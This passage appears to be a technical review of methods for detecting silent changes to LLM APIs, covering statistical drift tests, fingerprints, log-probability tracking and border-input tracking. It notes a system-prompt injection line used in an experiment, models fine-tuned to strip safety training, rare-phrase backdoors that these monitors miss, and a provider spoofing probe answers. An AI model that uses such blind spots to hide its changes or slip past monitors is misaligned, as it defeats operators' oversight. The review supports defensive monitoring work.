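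When PSI is properly calibrated, it has the same weakness as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is that large samples make very small shifts statistically significant. With 10,000 items per window and ten bins, a PSI of 0.004 is already significant, but few operators would want an alert for a shift that small.

Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any category has moved by more than a tolerable amount δ, instead of whether any has moved at all. They use a close relative of PSI, Σ (c_b − r_b)² / r_b, and set the alarm level for the worst case within the tolerance. With ten equal bins, 10,000 current items and an exactly known reference, a tolerance of one percentage point raises the 5% alarm level from about 0.0017 to about 0.014.

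Choosing the tolerance δ is difficult. Potgieter and colleagues recommend a multiple of the sampling error, so δ shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 customers and 20 categories, δ is only about 15 customers per category, or 0.15 percentage points, so much of the original problem with large samples returns. An operator that knows how much change it can accept would do better to set δ directly. The method also requires δ not to exceed the smallest reference share. If account deletions make up 0.1% of the reference data, no category can have a tolerance above 0.1 percentage points, so deletions need a separate test.

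A tolerance still treats all shifts of the same size alike. A shift of five percentage points of the agent's tool calls from order lookups to help-page searches is probably harmless, but a shift of the same size to refunds costs the shop money. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions before outcomes arrive, points to sequential methods that target only shifts that worsen performance. These methods need some estimate of performance, which again means paying for labels.

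Where labels are too expensive, the operator can at least make each alarm easy to investigate. *RADE* treats a nonzero drift statistic as a reason to investigate, not as a failure, because an update may have improved the outcomes. The statistic compares two versions on the same requests, so the operator also gets a list of the requests whose outcomes changed. If 20 out of 1,000 changed, someone can read all 20 in an afternoon and decide whether the new version handles them better or worse.

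## Experiments that compare full answers

The clearest evidence about a drift detector comes from experiments in which the researchers know whether the model has changed. They collect answers from a model, alter or replace it, collect more answers, and check whether the detector finds a difference between the two sets. These experiments have covered classical tests on text features, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on whole answers, fingerprints, and sequential tests of a single behavior.

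### Classical tests on features of text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to generated text with almost no adaptation. They asked five OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each. The models ranged from text-ada-001, with about 350 million parameters, to text-davinci-003, with 175 billion, and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI retired all of them except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in January 2024.

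The researchers measured 12 features of each text. Some are simple, such as word count, the use of words with more than six letters, and the use of common verbs. Others are reading ease, variety of vocabulary, sentiment, and aspects of style such as analytical language. The last is perplexity, which measures how poorly an older model, GPT-2, predicts the text. The researchers then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare two samples of texts on one feature at a time.

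When both samples came from the same model, with 11,000 texts in each, the p-values for perplexity ranged from 0.23 to 0.90, so none of the five comparisons gave a false alarm. When the samples came from different models, the largest gap D between the two curves ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, and the p-values were practically zero. Word count and long words worked about as well as the more elaborate features. Reading ease and the use of common verbs missed some model swaps even with 8,800 texts per sample.

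An update can also happen while the operator is collecting the current window, which then mixes old and new answers. Dima and colleagues simulated this by replacing a growing share of text-davinci-003's texts with its successor's. They compared collections in which the successor's share differed by 1 to 10 percentage points. With 22,000 texts per collection, word count separated all pairs that differed by 3 points, 84% of those that differed by 2, and none that differed by 1. Testing all the features together with a Bonferroni correction also detected every 3-point difference, so an operator doesn't have to guess the best feature in advance.

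These limits follow from how the test works. If the new model's share rises by δ, the largest gap between the curves, D, is δ times its value for a complete swap. For perplexity, a complete swap gives D = 0.365, so a difference of 5 percentage points should give about 0.018. The measured values were 0.017 and 0.020. With 22,000 texts per window, the 5% alarm level is about 0.013. D cannot exceed 1, so a difference of 1 percentage point moves the curves by at most 0.01, which is below the alarm level, and no feature could reveal it reliably. With 500 texts per window, the alarm level is about 0.086. A complete swap would still be obvious from perplexity, but a partial one would be detectable only once the new model had written about a quarter of the window.

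The results for mixed windows are probably somewhat optimistic. The successor's texts averaged about 284 tokens, against 107 for text-davinci-003, which explains why word count worked so well. An update that left length unchanged would be harder to detect. Also, none of the 1-point comparisons raised an alarm on any feature, although independent samples should produce some by chance at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paired collections probably shared most of their texts, which would remove sampling noise that is present in real monitoring.

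Another experiment changed the system prompt instead of the model. Dima and colleagues had the open model Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was unaltered, and the other two ended with a line that told the model to ignore what followed and then called the model either the saddest or the happiest LLM ever. Individual reviews looked normal, but the sentiment scores differed from those under the unaltered prompt, with p-values around 10⁻²⁵. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the "saddest" line and to 0.48 with the "happiest" one. The test detected both edits, but an operator could not have guessed what the "happiest" edit was from the direction of the shift.

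### Model Equality Testing

Features such as word count discard most of what an answer contains. A 2024 method by Gao and colleagues compares answers token by token. In their main simulations, it works as follows.

1. The tester fixes a set of 25 prompts. Each asks the model to continue a 100-character passage from Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish or Russian.
2. The tester collects 250 answers from the reference model and 250 from the model under test, an average of 10 per prompt. Each answer has at most 50 tokens.
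3. A similarity measure called the Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.
4. The tester computes MMD from these similarities.
5. To get a p-value, the tester draws 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model alone and counts how often their MMD is at least as large as the observed one.

An operator who can no longer sample the old model can replace the last step with a permutation test on the stored answers. The permutation test had similar power in a check on two models.

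If each word is one token, "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" match at three of four positions. But "Yes, you have 30 days" matches "You have 30 days" at none, because the extra word shifts everything after it. With this kernel, MMD has a simple form for each prompt:

MMD² = Σ over positions i and tokens v of (P_i(v) − Q_i(v))²

P_i(v) is the share of reference answers with token v at position i, and Q_i(v) is the same share for the model under test. The test therefore compares how common each token is at each position, but not how tokens combine. Suppose half of the reference answers are "refund approved" and half are "exchange refused", while half of the tested model's answers are "refund refused" and half are "exchange approved". Each token is equally common at each position in both sets, so MMD is zero although every answer has changed.

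Real changes to models rarely cancel out so neatly. Gao and colleagues tested the method on quantized models, whose weights have fewer digits to save memory, and on watermarked models, whose token choices carry a hidden statistical pattern. At an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, median power was 77.4%. The median hides large differences between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
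|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

On Gemma-2 9B, the test raised an alarm for 8-bit weights no more often than for the unchanged model. An operator therefore cannot assume that the test's power on one model applies to another.

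The test also had little power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and its power grew slowly with more samples. This switch can reduce accuracy, although many users would consider it harmless. On 20 coding problems, Llama-3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 67% at 32 bits and 39% at 16 bits, while Llama-3 8B had 17% at both.

Tests that count only identical answers did much worse than the Hamming kernel on most changes. On the Wikipedia prompts, MMD with the exact-match ("one-hot") kernel detected watermarking and both kinds of quantization in only 4% to 5% of trials, compared with 79% to 100% for the Hamming kernel. On coding prompts, where identical answers are probably more common, the one-hot kernel detected 4-bit weights in 77% of trials and the Hamming kernel detected them in all trials. A chi-square test on counts of exact answers also needed far more samples than the Hamming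 test. The exception was the 16-bit change, where exact-match tests reached full power with enough data.

Detection also depended on the language of the prompts. In one set of tests, the Hamming test detected 8-bit weights in 11% of trials with English passages and in 100% with French or Spanish ones. A company whose customers all write in English might still want some probe prompts in other languages, because they may make a change to the weights or serving software easier to detect.

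The test can also detect changes unrelated to the prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia samples and another on 1,000 samples of code. After one pass through either dataset, the test on Wikipedia prompts had more than 50% power. It detected the Wikipedia training sooner, but the code training also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A fixed set of general prompts can therefore detect some updates whose purpose the operator doesn't know.

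An operator that rents a model often receives plain text without the token boundaries and has to compare answers character by character, which makes changes harder to detect. For Llama-3 8B, detection of 4-bit weights fell from 93% to 38%, although using five times as many answers raised it to 100%. Complete model swaps were much easier to detect. Even with characters, the test detected every swap between model families in all trials, and only some swaps within the Llama family were harder, with detection rates as low as 53%.

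### Fingerprints for identifying a model

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes the model from others. Researchers originally developed many fingerprinting methods to identify unknown models, and a method that does this well can still be poor at detecting when a model changes.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind an application by asking it eight questions. A small neural network then predicts the model from the questions and answers. It picked the right one of 42 known model versions more than 95% of the time. Asking a model its name is much less reliable. Several open models answered that they were ChatGPT, probably because their developers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers.

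Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions whose answers differ as much as possible between model versions but stay as similar as possible when the same version runs with another system prompt, temperature or surrounding software. "Who created you?" worked well, as did harmful requests, since models refuse them in characteristic ways. To train the network to ignore differences between applications, they simulated many applications with a pool of 60 system prompts and random sampling settings.

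An operator monitoring an agent wants to notice many of those differences. If someone edits the shop agent's system prompt to make the agent refuse more refunds, a perfect identification method still returns the same model name. *LLMmap* can separate close relatives, such as two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 that accept inputs of different lengths, so it might detect a move to another listed version. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that some fingerprinting methods are explicitly designed to be unaffected by small changes to a model, and others can only choose from a fixed list of known models.

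Newer identification methods serve similar purposes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses requests for a "random" number, which each model picks in its own non-random way, to look for a fingerprint that stays the same across providers, temperatures and time. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) uses reasoning, mathematical ability, knowledge cutoff and formatting habits to detect when a reseller has substituted a cheaper model.

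Larger modifications to a model can prevent the *LLMmap* method from identifying its parent, but these failures don't make the method a useful drift alarm. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used *LLMmap* to match 22 suspect models to the parent models they might derive from. It ranked the correct parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11, with an AUC of about 0.70. After an update, a monitor based on *LLMmap* might report an unexpected model name or the old one, and neither result would measure how much the behavior had changed.

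### Fingerprints for detecting a change

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, designed a fingerprint for monitoring. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, each involving only a few tokens, and converts the answers into embeddings. For each prompt it compares the new answers with a baseline using the energy distance:

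E = 2 × mean distance(r, c) − mean distance(r, r′) − mean distance(c, c′)

The reference answers are r and r′ and the current ones are c and c′, as in the formula for MMD, but E uses distances instead of similarities. The system sums E over the prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using a sequential method related to the betting tests described earlier. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

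The researchers ran a model on their own server, took a fingerprint every hour and then made one change at a time:

| Planted change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of weights | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

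The temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect, which shows the benefit of adding up evidence over time. The change of serving software left the model's weights the same, and an operator renting the model would have had no other sign of it.

Leshin and colleagues report no alarms before the changes and exactly one after each, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates over repeated trials. Every comparison also uses the same baseline until an alarm occurs, so false alarms could cluster. Only a long test on an unchanged model would measure their rate.

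### Long conversations change the answers

All these methods send probe prompts in fresh sessions. But an agent's session accumulates text, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that this text changes the fingerprint in two ways.

When one model continues a conversation that another began, it partly imitates the earlier model's style. Tian tested this with eight-turn conversations in which a cheaper model took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5 after the fourth turn. A text classifier recognized that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was not Sonnet in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% after the takeover. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. The effect shrank when another model had paraphrased the earlier answers, which suggests that their original style caused much of it. Sessions in progress when a provider updates a model may therefore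 show less change than new ones.

The other effect causes false alarms. Tian used the Hamming MMD test to compare nine unchanged models with themselves, taking the reference answers from fresh conversations and the current answers from long ones. The test gave a false alarm in 55% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 11% when both samples came from fresh conversations. Answers to random-number questions also differed between fresh and long conversations. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma model chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

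These alarms are correct in that the distributions do differ, but the history causes the difference, not an update. Tian solves this by giving both samples the same history. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times, scores those replies and the audited reply on how closely they resemble the official model's style, and ranks all five. If the same model wrote them all, the audited reply is equally likely to take any rank. One turn gives little evidence, because with four references and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test can detect at most 25% of substitutions. After four turns, it detected 81% of substitutions in two commercial models, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

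This method suits a customer who suspects a reseller, since the official model is available for comparison. The old model is not available to an operator that suspects the official provider. That operator can instead save some long conversations during the reference period, along with several replies to each, and later send the same conversations again as probe prompts that include accumulated context.

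For an agent, the comparison should also include tool calls and results, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Tian ran a pilot with an agent-style system prompt and tool definitions. The ranking test still worked on locally run models, but the software never executed the tools, and only 1% of replies contained a tool call.

The ranking test also shows that the choice of score affects which changes raise an alarm. When the score came from a classifier that recognizes models by their style, harmless changes such as a different temperature seldom raised an alarm. A temperature change raised an alarm in every session when the score was based on the probability the official model gives to each token. An operator has to decide which of these changes should raise an alarm before choosing a score.

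### A sequential test of one behavior

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the operator chooses a behavior to monitor, such as toxicity, and supplies a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The test compares the scores of a baseline model and the current model, and reports a change only if the two distributions differ by more than a tolerance ε.

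Both models answer the same stream of prompts. Let b be the score of the baseline's answer and b′ the score of the current model's answer. The test is another series of bets, and it updates its wealth after each pair:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier pairs which scores have become more or less common. Its values stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so wealth never becomes negative. If φ(b) is 0.2, φ(b′) is −0.1 and ε is 0.0038, the wealth grows by a factor of about 1.295.

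The tolerance works because of the division by e^ε. The distance between the two score distributions is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. Wealth therefore cannot grow on average, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic readers would find a text. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs. More strongly altered versions needed fewer prompts. When the test compared a model with itself, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

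They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the growing set of scores after every batch. Its false-alarm rates were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% for the three models, against 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. With 24 runs per model, 8.3% is only two false alarms, so the result is consistent with the theory that repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate but adds little evidence for it.

In another experiment, they trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, and tested whether toxicity had changed. When they set ε to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected a change in all five versions. It detected a version's change less often as they raised ε toward that version's true distance from the original. The version with the largest shift, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic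 than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

The tolerance is again difficult to choose. For translation, Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance that adding examples to the prompt produced. With Llama 3 8B, this distance was small, and the test detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The switch improved the average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.17 to 0.30. With Llama 3 70B, adding examples had a much larger effect, which made the tolerance larger. A switch to Aya-23-35B then raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although the average BLEU score rose by more than half, from 0.079 to 0.123.

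The distance is also hard to interpret. In a case study on toxicity, the estimated distance for the more strongly altered models kept rising as the researchers added data. The same change can therefore appear inside or outside the tolerance, depending on the sample used to set the tolerance. Operators may find it easier to set limits in units they understand, such as the share of answers that misstate the return policy.

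### What an alarm tells the operator

A general test asks whether the answers have changed in any way that its kernel or features can register. A test of a named behavior asks whether one score has changed by more than the operator accepts. The difference matters most when an alarm arrives, as some possible changes to the shop's agent illustrate:

| Change | General test on probe answers | Test of whether the return policy is stated correctly |
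|---|---|---|
| New model with a different style, same policy answers | Alarm likely | No alarm expected |
| Customers hear 60 days instead of 30, other wording unchanged | Weak signal, and only if a probe asks about returns | Alarm likely if enough prompts ask about returns |
| Agent becomes rude | Alarm likely | No alarm expected |
| Agent misbehaves only when a message contains a rare phrase | No alarm expected | No alarm expected |

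The Hamming test gives a wrong number of days the same weight as a harmless synonym, and it averages the differences over all prompts. If one of 25 prompts asks about returns, the error changes only one token in the answers to that prompt. Scoring whether the policy answer is correct isolates the error. If the agent answers that prompt correctly all ten times in the reference window and wrongly all ten times in the current one, the probability of that split by chance is about 1 in 185,000.

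The general test is more useful for changes nobody anticipated, but the size of its statistic is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. In experiments on coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between versions of the same model. MMD didn't show which version was better. The operator can use a general test to decide when to run more expensive checks, and use tests of named behaviors to look for failures it already knows would be serious.

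Neither helps much with the rare phrase in the last row. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for such backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. Sampling more answers to the same prompts would not help either, because the old and new answers have the same distribution.

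## Experiments that track a single output token

Tests on full answers miss a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. But training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which usually shifts the probabilities of all its answers a little, including those to harmless questions. Most of these shifts are too small to notice in the text. Two methods, from overlapping research teams in Rennes and Toulouse, can be used to check for them in the first token of an answer. Log-probability tracking measures the token probabilities directly. Border Input Tracking uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny shift can change which one appears.

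### Why one token can be enough

To choose its first token, a model passes the prompt through all its layers and gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j

Nearly every weight the model uses on a prompt affects the logits. Fine-tuning, compression and most other modifications change weights throughout the model, so they change the logits even for prompts unrelated to the modification's purpose.

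*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some direct evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) even on unrelated text. It compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five tokens, it averaged the difference in activations over the texts. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". This trace mostly disappeared when the training data also included unrelated text, so a broad update may leave a weaker one. A drift monitor doesn't have to interpret the trace, because it only needs some probability to differ.

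Log probabilities reveal such differences with far fewer requests than the tokens do. Suppose an update raises the probability that an answer opens with "Hello" from 30% to 31%. An operator who counts opening words needs about 33,000 answers in each window to detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the endpoint also returns log probabilities, the operator sees the value for "Hello" rise from −1.204 to −1.171. If that value varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than ten requests per window are enough.

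### Log-probability tracking

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for a single token of output. The endpoint returns that token along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The tester repeats the request several times in each window and averages the log probability of each token. With ā_i for token i's average in the reference window, b̄_i for its average in the current window and M for the number of tokens seen in either, the test statistic is

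S = (1/M) × Σ | ā_i − b̄_i |

A token near the bottom of the list may appear in some responses but not others. When it is missing, the tester assigns it the lowest log probability listed in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

Suppose the averages for three opening tokens are −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 in the reference window and −0.56, −1.52 and −2.31 in the current one. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.01, and their mean, S, is 0.05. A permutation test on the pooled responses then gives the p-value.

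The method uses the probabilities computed before a token is chosen, so it avoids noise from the random choice of tokens. It is still affected by the rounding differences that come with changing server load.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change a method can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered variants of any open model:

| Modification | Range | Variants |
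|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one conversation per step | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one conversation per step | 10 |
| Deleting the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 |
| Deleting random weights | 1/1,024 of the weights to all of them | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation from 1/32,768 to 1 | 16 |

The number of steps, the share of weights or the size of the noise doubles from one variant to the next. The training data are real conversations between users and GPT-4, which resemble what the models already produce, so the change is hard to detect.

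The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They ran 1,000 tests of each variant against its original, with ten responses per prompt from each model, and 1,000 tests of each original against itself. They then computed AUCs from the two sets of test statistics. The comparison included the Hamming-kernel test of Gao and colleagues and a small knowledge benchmark that compares the two models' accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

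| Method | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, one prompt | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions, 100 prompts | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest difference between them is price. The costs assume hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Judging by the token counts, the $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour, but a complete test needs ten new responses. An operator could wait ten hours for them or send ten requests every hour for about $1.40 a year. The other two costs rest on the same assumption, so log-probability tracking remains at least a thousand times cheaper.

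The average AUC also hides how much the methods differ on small changes. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when about half of the model's weights were deleted. The algebra questions reached it at about one in 16, and log-probability tracking at one in 1,024, the smallest share in the benchmark. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Longer prompts hardly helped, since the AUC differed by only about 0.01 between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

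The method would probably be less accurate in service. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so it needs a false-alarm rate much lower than 5% per test. The researchers simulated other users' traffic on their own hardware, whereas a commercial provider may send successive requests to different processors, which probably adds noise. TinyChange also contains no backdoors, quantized models, new serving software or edited system prompts. The method's sensitivity to small weight changes suggests that it would detect many backdoors, but these experiments did not test that.

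### Why small LoRA updates are harder to detect

All three methods did worse on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every entry of a weight matrix separately, while LoRA freezes that matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the rank of 8 used in TinyChange, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

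The resulting updates are far smaller. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the distance between the original weights and the trained ones for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the benchmark:

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the model about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one.

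The researchers explain this geometrically. Any update to a matrix is a sum of perpendicular components with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and its total length is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). An update of rank 8 has at most eight components. If LoRA approximates the update that ordinary fine-tuning would have made, its best approximation keeps only the eight largest components, so its update is shorter.

This can explain only part of the gap. The eight largest of 1,000 components contain at least 8/1,000 of the sum of squares, so the best rank-8 approximation is at most about 11 times shorter than the full update, while the measured distances differ by factors of 250 to 3,000. In TinyChange, LoRA also altered only the attention layers and used the same very low learning rate as ordinary fine-tuning, although practitioners usually train LoRA with a higher one. Real LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect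 than those in the benchmark.

### Endpoints that hide log probabilities

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. The researchers sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) returned them.

The availability of log probabilities can also depend on the settings. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company has not offered them for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, since the first such model, o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that the GPT-5 series returns when log probabilities are requested. A user in a third, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from both versions by switching reasoning off, but the list came back empty when the user also requested output in a fixed format.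 An agent often runs with reasoning on and needs a fixed format for its tool calls, so its operator may be able to monitor the model only in a configuration that the agent never uses.

A provider can also make the probe more expensive or less reliable. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter. This makes each request about 12 times as expensive, although one request an hour would still cost less than $2 a year. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the prompt "x" and return stored log probabilities.

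### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Without log probabilities, an operator sees only which token the model outputs, and a small shift in probability seldom changes that token. To make such shifts easier to detect, the operator can choose prompts on which the model is almost undecided. This idea predates LLM services. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) monitored image classifiers with inputs close to the boundary between two labels, and tested the method on trojaned (backdoored), compressed and fine-tuned models, among others. If tampering changes the label of each such input independently with probability p, s inputs detect the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. To reach 99%, the tester needs seven inputs when p is 50% but about 460 when p is 1%, so finding sensitive inputs greatly reduces the number of queries.

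In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) called them "border inputs" and used them to identify the processor a model runs on. They searched for border inputs by following the model's gradients, which requires access to the weights. They judged this search unsuitable for LLMs because it was unstable and needed too much memory.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with trial and error. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), sends many short prompts several times each at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts whose first output token varies.

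Low temperature matters because the serving software divides the logits by the temperature T before it applies the softmax. If only two tokens, A and B, are plausible and A's logit is higher by Δ, then

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Suppose an update raises Δ by 0.01. The table shows the probability of A before and after, for one prompt on which the tokens tied (Δ = 0) and one on which A led clearly (Δ = 1):

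| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

The derivative of p_A with respect to Δ is p_A(1 − p_A)/T, which is 1/(4T) at a tie. A single answer is A or not A, with variance p_A(1 − p_A). For a small change δ in the logit gap, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one answer is therefore

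R² = δ² × p_A(1 − p_A) / T²

At a tie, R² equals δ²/(4T²) and grows without limit as T approaches zero. When A leads by Δ, p_A(1 − p_A) is roughly exp(−Δ/T). As T approaches zero, this shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so R² also goes to zero. If the operator knows the old distribution, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 6.2/R² answers. For the tied prompt and δ = 0.01, that means about 247,000 answers at temperature 1, about 2,500 at 0.1 and 25 at 0.01.

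### The phase-transition theorem

Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and a small change anywhere in the weights. Let h be the direction of the change, J the matrix that gives each logit's response to each weight, and p the vector of token probabilities. Then

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h, where Σ = diag(p) − p pᵀ

The part after 1/T² is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on the prompt and the temperature only through this ratio. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. The theorem states:

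if k = 1, SNR²(h) → 0 as T → 0
if k ≥ 2, SNR²(h) → ∞ as T → 0, for almost every direction h

As the temperature approaches zero, a prompt with a single top token becomes useless for detecting small changes, while a prompt with tied top tokens becomes extremely sensitive to them. The exception is a change that moves all the tied logits by the same amount, because it leaves the tie in place.

Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they observed to rounding and to fluctuations on the server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the effect of these fluctuations with an experiment that asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New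 York City".

The sensitivity of a real border input is therefore finite. If the gap between two logits fluctuates by 0.01 from request to request, an update that moves it by 0.0001 will hardly change how often each token appears. Border inputs also depend on the serving software. When Thinking Machines switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on server load, all 1,000 answers were identical. If a provider adopted such software, B3IT would have few or no border inputs at temperature 0. The operator could still search at a slightly higher temperature, but in the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tried, doing so produced more border inputs of lower quality.

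### How B3IT works and how often it errs

The operator first sends candidate prompts of about one token, three times each, and keeps those whose first output token varies, called border inputs. If two tokens are equally likely, the operator will detect a border input in three tries 75% of the time. The operator then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. At every later check, the operator sends five border inputs three times each at the same temperature.

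In the simplest version of the test, the operator raises an alarm if any token appears in one window but not in the other. Suppose there are n₁ reference answers and n₂ current ones to a prompt, and all tied tokens are equally likely. If the model has not changed and k tokens tie, then

probability of a false alarm ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the number of tied tokens has gone from k₁ to k₂, with s tokens in common, then

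probability of a missed change ≤ (s/k₁)^n₁ × (s/k₂)^n₂

An update usually breaks the tie between two tokens, so that only one of them still appears. With 50 reference answers, the probability of missing this change is at most 2⁻⁵⁰. Chauvin and colleagues also prove that, for two tied tokens and equal windows of n answers, the two error probabilities of any test sum to at least 2^−(n+1). Their bounds for the simple rule sum to ten times that value, so the rule is close to the best possible.

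False alarms are much more common with only three current answers. Three answers to an unchanged border input are all the same a quarter of the time, so with five prompts the simple rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. Ten current answers per prompt would reduce the false alarm rate to about 1%.

The experiments avoid the problem by using a graded statistic, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between old and new token shares. If the reference shares are 50/50, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The operator averages the distance over the five prompts. If an update breaks all five ties, the average is at least 0.5. Chance alone produces an average that high in (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, of checks. Hourly checks would still give about nine false alarms a year, so the operator should confirm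 an alarm with a few more requests.

### Laboratory results and coverage

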